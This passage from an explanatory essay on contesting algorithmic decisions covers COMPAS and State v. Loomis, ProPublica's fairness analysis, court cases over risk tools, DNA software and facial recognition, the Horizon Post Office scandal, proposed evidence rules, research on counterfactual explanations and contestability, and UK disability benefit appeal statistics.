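The presentence report, which gives a judge background on the offender, included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of offending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violence. It also warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

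Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated due process. He objected to its secrecy, its reliance on group data and its use of gender. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three objections in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The court responded to the secrecy argument that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in the COMPAS report, including one that recorded 12 previous arrests. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The judge had seen the same report as Loomis, whereas in an earlier US Supreme Court case a judge had sentenced a man to death partly on the basis of information the defendant was never shown.

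This reply deals with secret facts but not with a secret formula. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests, but he couldn't find out whether they had raised his score by one point or five. The judge knew no more than he did, which is not very reassuring. Loomis's expert, David Thompson, testified that the court didn't even know whether COMPAS was comparing him with people from Wisconsin.

Loomis argued that the use of group data violated his right to an individualized sentence. Wisconsin's corrections department explained that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision will get a medium or high violence risk score even if he has never committed a violent offense. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score might be unconstitutional, but held that a judge may consider the score along with other factors and should disregard it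 if it doesn't fit the person.

Loomis and the state couldn't agree on how COMPAS used gender, because Northpointe kept the method secret. Loomis thought the tool treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared men with other men. The court reasoned that men reoffend more often on average, so taking gender into account makes the scores more accurate. It added that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his gender. Loomis had not claimed a breach of equal protection, the usual constitutional objection to treating men and women differently, so the court didn't decide that question.

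The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and Loomis's lawyer acknowledged that he would not have challenged that sentence if the judge had never mentioned the tool. These statements made it hard to show that the score had harmed Loomis. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Do the warnings help a judge?

Under *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge may not use a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, and a presentence report that includes COMPAS scores must warn that:

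- the developer has kept secret how the tool weighs different factors;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs regular monitoring and updating;
- it was meant for decisions by the corrections department, not for sentencing.

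According to a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), these warnings are unlikely to make judges much more skeptical, because the warnings don't indicate how serious the criticisms are and most judges can't evaluate a statistical tool themselves.

The case supports this criticism, because the judge cited the scores when he refused probation even though the presentence report had already warned him about the main limits on using them. If another judge sees a score of 8 for a man she had thought fairly safe, the warnings give her reasons to doubt it, but they don't help her decide whether to treat it as a 7 or a 4, or ignore it. Automation bias may lead her to accept the 8.

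It would be more useful to tell a sentencing judge what share of people in Wisconsin with a COMPAS score of 8 were arrested again within two years, and how much that share varied between groups. The Wisconsin Supreme Court couldn't require this because nobody had done the study. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court didn't understand how COMPAS worked and had refused to let Northpointe, its developer, file a brief.

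The requirement to give independent reasons is also weaker than it sounds, since a judge can nearly always cite a criminal record or a serious offense. The limits on using the score do help a defense lawyer answer a prosecutor who cites it to seek a longer sentence. But the ruling was also favorable to equivant, the company behind COMPAS, whose *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* stresses that the state can continue to use the tool to aid judges.

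### ProPublica and Northpointe

In May 2016, seven weeks before the ruling, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Its journalists checked which of thousands of people scored in 2013 and 2014 were charged with a new crime within two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as "higher risk". ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the Wisconsin court cited the investigation.

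| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all defendants who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized COMPAS's errors. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who reoffended, white defendants were much more likely to have been rated low risk.

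Northpointe replied in July 2016 that a judge sees only a defendant's score, not whether the defendant will reoffend, and so needs to know what the score means. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same for Black and white defendants, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants who received it reoffended. The tool also ranked people about equally well within each group, giving a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender about 70% of the time.

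Both sides' figures can be right because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffended. Take two groups of 1,000 people, in which 500 and 300 people will reoffend. Suppose the tool finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it rates higher risk do reoffend:

- In the group with 500 reoffenders, the tool rates 500 people higher risk. Of these, 300 reoffend and 200 don't. The 200 are 40% of the 500 people who would never have reoffended.
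- In the group with 300 reoffenders, it rates 300 people higher risk. Of these, 180 reoffend and 120 don't. The 120 are only 17% of the 700 people who would never have reoffended.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova put the relationship into an equation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people rated higher risk who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates higher risk. If v and c are the same for both groups, the group with the larger p must have a higher false positive rate, unless the tool predicts perfectly. Equalizing the rates therefore requires letting v or c differ, and a rating of "higher risk" could then mean something different for each group.

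The equation doesn't show which measure is fairer. Northpointe's measure describes what a score means to the judge who reads it, while ProPublica's describes who is harmed by its mistakes. Both measures count new charges, not new crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behavior, the difference in base rates is partly a difference in policing, and Northpointe's 63% is too high. The economist Matias Barenstein later found that ProPublica had made a data error that overstated reoffending overall, but the error hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates.

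### Why a defendant could do little with these figures

A Black defendant with a COMPAS score of 7 can tell the judge that 45% of Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend were also rated higher risk. He can't show that he is one of them, because nobody knows yet whether he will reoffend. The prosecutor can answer that 63% of Black defendants rated higher risk did reoffend.

The figures also don't give the judge a way to correct his score. If she took two points off every Black defendant's score, she would be sentencing people by race. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge based on statistics showing racial disparities in Georgia's death sentences, because a defendant had to prove discrimination in his own case.

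The evidence is more useful to a legislature or corrections department deciding whether to use the tool, or where to set the line between low and higher risk. A prisoner or defendant can also use it if the law requires the authorities to check their tools, as happened in Canada.

### What other challengers obtained

| Person | Role of the algorithm | What he obtained | What he didn't obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
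| Walls, Kansas | Rated him high-risk for probation | A new sentencing and his full assessment | The developer's proprietary material |
| Jeffrey Ewert, Canada | Rated his risk in prison | A declaration that the prison service had broken the law | A finding that the tools were biased |
| Glenn Rodríguez, New York | Counted against him at a parole hearing | Parole at a later hearing | The weights behind his score |
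| Corey Pickett, New Jersey | Linked his DNA to a crime | Access to the source code for his experts | Dismissal of the case |
| Francisco Arteaga, New Jersey | Picked him out as a robbery suspect | Information about the face search | Dismissal of the case |

Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due to get probation. An assessment called the LSI-R rated him high-risk, which puzzled his lawyer, since Walls had no violent record and no alcohol or drug problem. The judge gave the lawyer only the cover page, which listed total scores under general headings, and placed Walls under a program called community corrections instead of ordinary court supervision.

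In *State v Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence because he could not challenge information in his LSI-R risk assessment that he had not seen. State law allowed community corrections only for people whom the LSI-R rated at least a moderate risk, so the trial judge had to rely on it. The appeal judges ordered the trial court to disclose the questions, the answers and the number of points for each.

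The disclosure Walls won is probably worth more than the list of answers Loomis had. An LSI-R score is essentially a tally of 54 items, so Walls could see how a wrong answer had affected his score. But his lawyer had not asked for proprietary material, and the judges excluded it from their order. They also did not publish the decision as a precedent.

Rodríguez found what he believed was a wrong answer in his COMPAS assessment: an evaluator had recorded notable disciplinary issues, although he had gone about ten years without an infraction. The law professor Rebecca Wexler explained that he couldn't show the parole board how much this answer mattered, because Northpointe kept the weights secret. The board might have reconsidered if the answer had raised his score from 3 to 8, but he had no grounds for complaint if it had made no difference.

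### Ewert and the duty to check

Ewert, a Métis prisoner, complained in 2000 that Canada's prison service was using psychological and risk assessment tools that nobody had shown to be accurate for Indigenous people. The results could affect his security classification, his chances of parole and his escorted absences. The prison service admitted there were concerns. According to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*, the service closed his complaint in 2005 with a promise to review the tools. Two courts relied on the promised review when they dismissed his case in 2007, but the service never completed it.

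Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about prisoners is accurate. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2018) explains that prison authorities must therefore show that the tools work for Indigenous prisoners. Ewert succeeded on this point because the service had known of a credible concern about the tools for years and had not investigated it. He didn't have to prove that his own scores were wrong, or even that the tools were biased.

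This is a much better rule for prisoners than the one in *Loomis*, because the prison service, unlike a prisoner, has the data to test its tools. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* describes a partial victory in which Ewert's constitutional claims failed, but he won a declaration about five tools after eighteen years. The remedy was weak, because the declaration did not by itself lower his security level or get him parole.

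### DNA software and face searches

Prosecutors in New Jersey wanted to use a program called TrueAllele to link the defendant, Pickett, to a shooting. TrueAllele estimates how much more likely a mixed DNA sample would be if it included a particular person's DNA than if it didn't. Its developer, Cybergenetics, treated the source code as a trade secret and would let Pickett's experts inspect it only under strict conditions. The experts objected that they couldn't properly test about 170,000 lines of code that way.

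In 2021 an appeals court ordered that the experts be allowed to examine the code under a protective order, which would keep it from becoming public. The trial judge had to decide whether the program was reliable enough for a jury to hear its results, and the appeals court didn't think he could do so fairly if only the developer had examined the code. The appeals court also knew that independent reviewers had found errors in similar programs.

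Arteaga became a suspect in an armed robbery after police in New York ran an image from security cameras through facial recognition software. Witnesses then picked him from a set of photographs. In 2023 the New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose information about the software, including its error rates, and how the police had used it. This information mattered even if the prosecution didn't present the match to the jury, because if the software often picked the wrong person, Arteaga could argue that the police had shown the witnesses a photograph of an innocent lookalike.

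Other defendants have lost. In 2015 a California appeals court refused to make TrueAllele's developer disclose its source code to a man accused of murder. So American law doesn't guarantee defendants access to source code even at trial, though they have better arguments for it at that stage.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post offices, on evidence from the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon. Prosecutors treated shortfalls shown by the software as proof of theft, fraud or false accounting, though in many cases no money was missing.

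English law once required the prosecution to show that a computer was working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office was among those who wanted this changed, because cases could fail on technical grounds. Parliament repealed the requirement from 2000. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

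A subpostmaster could therefore defeat the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the fault records. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, asked for more information about Horizon's errors before her 2010 trial. She didn't get what she needed, and the jury convicted her. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

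By then about 550 subpostmasters had sued the Post Office together. They could afford experts and got access to many of the fault records, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Parliament later passed a law that quashed hundreds of convictions at once when it took effect on 24 May 2024, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. It also cleared people who had never appealed. But the law covers only Horizon cases. In June 2026 people convicted on evidence from Capture, an earlier Post Office system, were still trying to clear their names, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026).

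Parliament has been slower to change the presumption that made the convictions easier. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it in January 2025. The call for evidence has closed, but the government has not published an outcome, and the presumption still applies.

The academic project Probable Futures proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution and sorting software into three tiers, with the closest scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems and the least for regulated, rule-based devices. This seems sensible, because a court shouldn't need an expert for every speed camera, but the side with the fault records should have to prove that a complex system worked. Horizon was an accounting program, not a probabilistic one, so the tiers would also need to depend on a system's size and known faults.

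### The stalled US rule on AI evidence

Under Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert witness who relies on software has to show that her methods are reliable. The rule doesn't clearly apply to a police officer who testifies that he entered a photograph and the software returned the defendant's name, because he isn't giving an expert opinion and may not know how the software works.

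A proposed Rule 707 would have closed this gap. The UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* gives the original wording, which applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. It exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. The judiciary published the draft for comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

In May 2026 the committee responsible for the rule decided not to move it forward. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Commenters also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. Some thought no rule was needed yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that courts were already hearing such evidence, especially in criminal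 cases.

The committee's new draft covers only artificial intelligence. It would require notice to the other side and, ordinarily, an expert, but a court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it would take more than three years for any version to take effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

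The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested treating AI output as hearsay, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). A witness generally can't repeat another person's statement to prove that it is true, and under Bellin's proposal she couldn't repeat a chatbot's either, unless an exception applied. Furman points out that the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, which nobody can do with software. That is a reason to exclude unreliable output, but it doesn't help a court decide which output is reliable, so judges would probably still need something like the Rule 702 tests.

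### Why access is easier to win at trial

Rule 707 wouldn't have helped Loomis even if it had applied in Wisconsin, because the rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing. For the same reason, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin didn't consider his argument that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence. At trial, by contrast, the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and a judge can exclude evidence that nobody has properly tested, so a prosecutor who wants to use a DNA result has a strong reason to get the software's developer to cooperate.

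At sentencing, the judge can consider almost any information that seems reliable, and the defendant has to show that it was wrong or improper. A prisoner seeking parole usually has even fewer rights. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that the Constitution doesn't entitle prisoners to parole. It also held that where state law creates an expectation of release, a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons can satisfy due process.

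A defendant's chances also depend on how much the case relies on the algorithm. A DNA match may be the main evidence against a defendant, whereas a judge can describe a risk score as one factor among many and say that the sentence would have been the same without it. Walls got his full assessment partly because Kansas law made the score a condition of the stricter supervision. Loomis's judge had more freedom to disregard the score, which made it harder for Loomis to prove that the score had influenced his sentence.

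More than nine in ten American convictions follow a guilty plea, so most defendants never reach trial, where their rights to test the evidence are strongest. Courts could help these defendants without holding a second trial by disclosing every answer and the points it added, as in *Walls*, and letting a defense expert inspect the weights under a protective order, as in *Pickett*. Rodríguez could then have shown the parole board whether the disputed answer had changed his score.

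## What information does a person need to contest a decision?

An explanation can be true but useless for challenging a decision. For example, a letter might correctly tell a food stamp claimant that she has used her three months of benefits, but not whether the programmers left out the exception that covers her.

The information she needs depends on what went wrong:

| Error | Information that would expose it | Example |
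|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The input record and the source of each entry | A stranger's phone bill in a credit file |
| Unlawful or miscoded rule | The rule as the software applies it, for comparison with the law | Colorado's asset limits for breast cancer patients |
| Wrong calculation | The intermediate steps and totals | Scores that Idaho's assessors copied and added up by hand |
| Unsuitable model | Validation results showing how accurate the model is for people like her | Canadian risk tools that nobody had shown to work for Indigenous prisoners |
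| Unequal treatment | Outcomes for comparable people | The use of nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits model |

A statement of reasons may help her work out which of these to ask for, but it can't replace them. European law doesn't settle what information she needs. According to *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, specifies how to turn its provisions on explaining and contesting decisions into system requirements. Computer scientists have mostly focused on counterfactual explanations.

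### Why "earn $4,000 more" doesn't show a mistake

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to a person's data that would change the model's decision.

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every $1,000 of annual income and three for every year in their current job, and subtracts two for every late payment. It approves anyone with at least 50 points. A woman earns $38,000, has worked in her job for four years and has two late payments on file. Her score is 38 + 12 − 4 = 46, so the lender refuses her.

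The lender tells her that she would have got the loan if she had earned $4,000 more. This is true, because 42 + 12 − 4 = 50. It's also useful for recourse, since she could work more hours and apply again.

Suppose the late payments in her file belong to someone else. Without them she has 50 points, so the lender should have approved her. The lender's statement about the $4,000 is still true, because it describes how the model treats the file, even if the file is wrong. She therefore can't use the statement to tell whether the refusal was correct.

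If the lender had told her that she would have qualified without the two late payments, she would have spotted the mistake at once. She would also have qualified with a pay rise. Which change is "smallest" depends on how the lender compares a pay rise with two late payments, and there is no obvious way to compare them.

### Which grounds a counterfactual can support

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) ask when a counterfactual gives someone a basis for demanding that an organization revoke its decision. They set a fairly low standard. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it doesn't have to be enough to overturn the decision.

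Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If a job applicant learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, that alone may justify a review. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was rejected for low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. To contest this, he would have needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview, and to show that his illness explained the result and didn't affect his work.

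One counterfactual may not be enough to rule out discrimination. A model might still reject a Black woman if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. These tests don't help with recourse, because people can't change their race or age to get a job.

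The second ground is that a generally accurate model is wrong about a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a man will suffer from chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" reveals the faulty reasoning, but only if he knows enough medicine to recognize it.

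Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find wrong data. Suppose a bank tells a woman that it would have given her a mortgage if her debt payments had been below 40% of her income. If she knows they are 30%, she has found an error. But the bank could have given her another true counterfactual that didn't mention her debt payments. Showing her the file would be easier and more reliable.

An organization may also choose the true statement that least exposes its mistakes. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the system. Their analysis assumes a fully automated decision. If an official made the final decision, the person would also need to know how the official used the model's output.

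### A formal definition of a contestable decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) mathematically defines contesting a decision, as distinct from seeking recourse.

For a loan, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she wouldn't. Let p(x) be the true probability that someone with her data x would repay. The lender wants to approve applicants whose probability is above a threshold τ. But it has only a model's estimate, p̂, and a record of her data, x̃, which may contain errors. It therefore approves her if p̂(x̃) > τ. A decision can be wrong in two ways:

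- It is "normatively contestable" if it doesn't match y, for example because the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.
- It is "epistemically contestable" if p̂(x̃) and p(x) lead to different decisions, meaning that the lender has misjudged what her true data warrant.

Suppose a lender requires an 80% probability of repayment. If a woman's true probability is 90% and the model estimates 70%, the refusal is epistemically contestable. If a man's true probability is 70%, the lender followed its policy correctly in refusing him, even if he would have repaid. He'll have a hard time proving that he would have, since the lender never made the loan.

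Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual can reveal an error in someone else's case. In a simplified version of their example, an applicant's true probability of repayment equals their credit quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold for a loan is 50%. The model wrongly doubles the probability for everyone below 0.5. An applicant at 0.20 is refused with an estimate of 40%, while one at 0.26 receives a loan with an estimate of 52%, although their true probability of repayment is 26%.

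The two applicants' true probabilities are 20% and 26%, so the lender should have refused both, though the refused applicant could reasonably complain that the lender approved someone almost identical. Two other common methods, LIME and Anchors, have similar limits. LIME estimates whether each factor raises or lowers the score for people with similar data. Anchors finds conditions that nearly always produce the same decision. These results are a reason to be cautious about the suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation.

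### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of stronger evidence. The simplest is proof that the data was wrong. If the woman whose file lists a stranger's late payments proves the mistake and the model approves her corrected file, the lender must either change its decision or admit that it doesn't trust its model.

The second kind is disagreement between equally good models. A developer can usually build many models that fit the data about equally well, for example by changing a random starting number. Suppose six out of ten such models would refuse an applicant and four would approve her. A model picked at random from the ten has at least a 40% chance of being wrong, whichever decision is right.

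This result helps her less than it seems to, because the 40% applies before anyone knows which model the lender picked. If she should be refused, the four models that approve her are wrong and the lender's refusal was correct. The disagreement between the models shows that her result depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for a review but doesn't show that the lender should have approved her.

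The third kind is evidence that the model never considered. For example, the daughter who cares for an aged care applicant may be planning to move overseas. The paper proves that, if the probabilities are accurate, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. The proof counts all mistakes equally, which fits a threshold of 50%. A lender with a threshold of 80% is willing to turn away many good borrowers to avoid a few bad loans. More evidence could then reduce the cost of its mistakes but increase their number.

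These definitions hold a lender to its own standards, so they don't cover objections that the threshold is too strict or that the training data reflect discrimination. They also suit predictions better than most benefit decisions, because a tribunal can establish whether a claimant has a child living with her, but a borrower can't prove that she will repay.

According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all this evidence. That looks optimistic for evidence that models disagree, since October's German ruling on SCHUFA found no right to know how scientifically sound a scoring model is.

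### A right to test the system

Stewart proposes "evidentiary rights", which would let people verify their data, compare their treatment with that of others and test the system themselves. Testing would work like this:

1. After an adverse decision, the person has 30 days to request access to a test version of the system.
2. The organization provides the version of the model that made the decision. If it hasn't kept that version, the law presumes in the person's favor.
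3. She submits up to 50 variations of her data and sees the resulting scores, but not the model's internal workings.
4. If a change that shouldn't matter reverses the result or moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, she has grounds for an appeal, and the organization has to justify the difference.

In Stewart's example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer now has to explain why the year matters, although the result doesn't prove unlawful age discrimination.

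The main difference from an ordinary counterfactual explanation is that Maria chooses which change to test. The food stamp claimant could likewise add the child missing from her record and see whether the system approved her. If it did, she could use that result and the child's birth certificate to prove that an error had changed the decision.

Stewart also compared the quality of explanations in the legal cases described earlier. Challengers with access to evidence won 94% of the time, whether they had a detailed explanation or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. This is weak support for the argument that explanations aren't enough, because Stewart coded all the cases alone and the data are inconsistent. The text describes three lost cases as having had access to evidence, but the case list records that they had none.

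The numbers in the proposal are also provisional. The 15-point threshold rests partly on informal testing, and regulators would have to adjust it for different systems.

### What claimants and their advisers ask for

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews held in 2023 with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. Seven knew little about AI, seven a moderate amount and seven a lot. Each read a fictional letter from their city that accused them of renting illegally, mentioned a possible fine of up to €21,750 and said the city used an AI system. The researchers based the system on a risk score that Amsterdam had designed but not put into use by January 2024.

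The participants then received an information sheet that listed how much different factors had raised their risk, such as 3.87 for the street code. All of them wanted to know first why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't learn that from these numbers. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. A homeowner can't do much with a street code, whereas she could respond to a claim that she has no permit by producing it.

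Participants became more interested in the system itself when they imagined being falsely accused of renting out a home, because the accusation would be hard to disprove. Those who knew little about AI mostly didn't see how they would use information about its workings. People with experience in AI fairness wanted to question the weights and how the developers had built the system. Many participants wanted help from an independent third party, and they thought challenging the system itself would be more feasible in a group.

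This was a small study of a hypothetical accusation, and the researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts. People who depend on a public agency may be less willing to object at all. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes research on people seeking land in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. Fear, limited legal knowledge and unequal power kept them from contesting decisions. Support from intermediaries such as lawyers and charity workers helped them contest those decisions.

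In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) designed an interface for those intermediaries to use when contesting the results of a welfare fraud detection system. They worked with social counselors, who help clients deal with public agencies. They first studied what the counselors needed to know, then drew up requirements, then designed and evaluated rough and more polished versions of the interface.

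The counselors prioritized information about the procedure and tools for exploring how the system's predictions change. They also wanted explanations to be short and to take account of how upsetting the information could be for clients. Conversational explanations let them ask questions flexibly, although a language model's explanation may not match how a system reached its result. The study is good evidence of what counselors would use, but it does not show that their clients would win more often.

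The two studies suggest that an agency should prepare two sets of information. The claimant needs a copy of her file and a short letter stating the alleged problem, the evidence, the rule and the deadline. Her adviser may also need the rule as coded, the validation results, a way to test the system and anonymized outcomes for similar people. Most claimants would have little use for these, but an adviser can use them for many clients.

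### What the BOSCO ruling adds

In Spain, people on low incomes apply for a discount on their electricity bills through their supplier, which uses the government's BOSCO program to check whether they qualify. Civio, a group that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council told the government to provide the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two courts also refused to order the code's release, citing intellectual property and security.

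In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled for Civio, deciding that these concerns didn't outweigh the public's interest in checking how the state uses software to apply the law.

BOSCO applies fixed rules, so an expert can compare its code with the regulations and look for a missing exception. The specification might not reveal one, because it describes what the programmers were supposed to write. But the code wouldn't show that the system has the wrong income for a particular applicant.

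The code of a machine learning system is less informative, because much of the system's behavior depends on its training data. An expert would need the trained model and its validation results as well. Civio also brought its case under freedom of information law, so the ruling didn't reverse anyone's refusal. An applicant who finds a fault in the code still has to appeal.

### Secrecy, gaming and confidential inspection

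The risk of gaming depends on what a system measures. Someone who learns the income limit in BOSCO still needs a low income to qualify, and the limit is already in the regulations. But if people know which patterns trigger a fraud investigation, some will avoid them. Stewart would therefore let only licensed representatives or regulators test fraud detection systems.

For most other decisions, Stewart thinks 50 queries are too few to map a complex model. Stewart also points out that American civil rights groups have sent matched pairs of applicants to landlords since 1968 to test for discrimination, without the gaming that people feared. The comparison isn't perfect, because a loan applicant who tests a model might learn exactly what income to invent, though the lender can ask for payslips.

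Huang and Grote also warn that well-off people are better placed to benefit from what they learn about a model, and that repeated queries can reveal personal data or let someone reconstruct the model. Limiting queries reduces these risks, but also makes it less likely that someone with a genuine complaint will find the error.

The organization could cheat too. A company might program its test version to ignore names and graduation years while the real system still uses them, as some carmakers cheated in emissions tests. Stewart suggests unannounced checks by regulators and penalties for treating test queries differently from real ones.

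Confidential inspection by experts, which a New Jersey court ordered for DNA software, deals with most objections based on trade secrets and security. It is probably the best arrangement for fraud models and private companies' scoring models. But someone has to pay the expert, and the person affected has to rely on findings she can't check herself.

Confidentiality could also prevent the expert from warning other people about a fault. Courts could reduce this problem by letting experts disclose errors and error rates while keeping the code secret. Agencies should normally publish code that applies fixed eligibility rules. They have much less reason to keep it secret, because the public already has a right to read the law that the code is supposed to apply.

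## How many wrong decisions can individual appeals correct?

If an expert finds a missing exception in a benefits program, a claimant can use that to win her appeal. Most people who receive a wrong decision probably never appeal, though. How many errors appeals correct depends on both how many people challenge and how often they win:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share contested × share of those challenges that succeed

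Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those appeals succeed, the appeals correct 800 refusals and 9,200 stand. A tribunal that caught every error would correct only another 200. Doubling the share of people who appeal would correct another 800 if the success rate stayed the same.

### Why the success rate isn't the error rate

Official figures can't supply all the values this equation needs, because nobody knows which decisions are wrong until someone checks them. An agency can only publish the success rate for everyone who appeals.

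Suppose the agency in the example refused 100,000 people, 90,000 of them correctly. Of those 90,000, 200 also appeal, and they all lose. The tribunal has overturned 800 of the 1,200 decisions appealed, or 67%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. The success rate is much higher than the error rate because people who know they qualify are more likely to appeal.

The published figures would be the same if the agency had wrongly refused 50,000 people and only 1,000 of them had appealed. Appeals would then have corrected 1.6% of the errors instead of 8%.

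A low appeal rate doesn't show that people are satisfied, either. Australia's aged care minister treated a small number of reviews as a sign that the assessment tool was working. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has made a similar argument, responding to criticism of its record at appeal by pointing out that few people appeal. Ken Butler of the charity Disability Rights UK replies that the DWP's own research found that ill health, stress or a lack of faith in the outcome had kept many disabled people from appealing.

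### Disability benefits in the UK

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people with the extra costs of a disability. A health professional assesses the claimant and a DWP official makes the decision. PIP decisions are not known to be algorithmic, but they are useful here because the DWP publishes figures for each stage of a challenge.

Since 2013, most claimants have had to ask for an internal review, called a mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal to an independent tribunal (CPAG, *Mandatory Reconsideration in 2024*, 2024). The figures below, from DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), cover decisions in England and Wales that followed an assessment between January 2021 and December 2025. An award review is a later check on someone who already receives PIP.

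| Stage | Initial decisions | Award reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Total decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Share of decisions for which claimants requested a reconsideration | 20% | 12% |
| Share of completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Share of decisions that claimants appealed | 7% | 4% |
| Share of appeals that DWP conceded before a hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Share of hearings that claimants won | 65% | 80% |
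| Share of all decisions that a tribunal overturned at a hearing | 3% | 1% |

In November 2026 a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn. UK Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) records the government's answer, which was 3%. Claimants win 65% of hearings. Both figures are correct, but reading 3% as the error rate assumes that every uncontested decision was right, and the 65% covers only the decisions that people took to a hearing.

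The 3% also leaves out people who won earlier. Adding the reconsiderations that changed an award and the appeals that DWP conceded gives roughly 250,000 changed decisions, or about 7% of initial decisions. The figure is approximate because some people had their award changed twice and some appeals were still undecided. It also isn't an exact count of mistakes, since a claimant may have won with a medical report that the first official never saw.

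The Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026) states that over a quarter of PIP decisions "that are checked" are wrong. This fairly describes the reconsideration figures for all types of PIP decision, but DWP checked those decisions because claimants had disputed them, so the figure doesn't show how many unchecked decisions were wrong.

### Denials in Medicare Advantage

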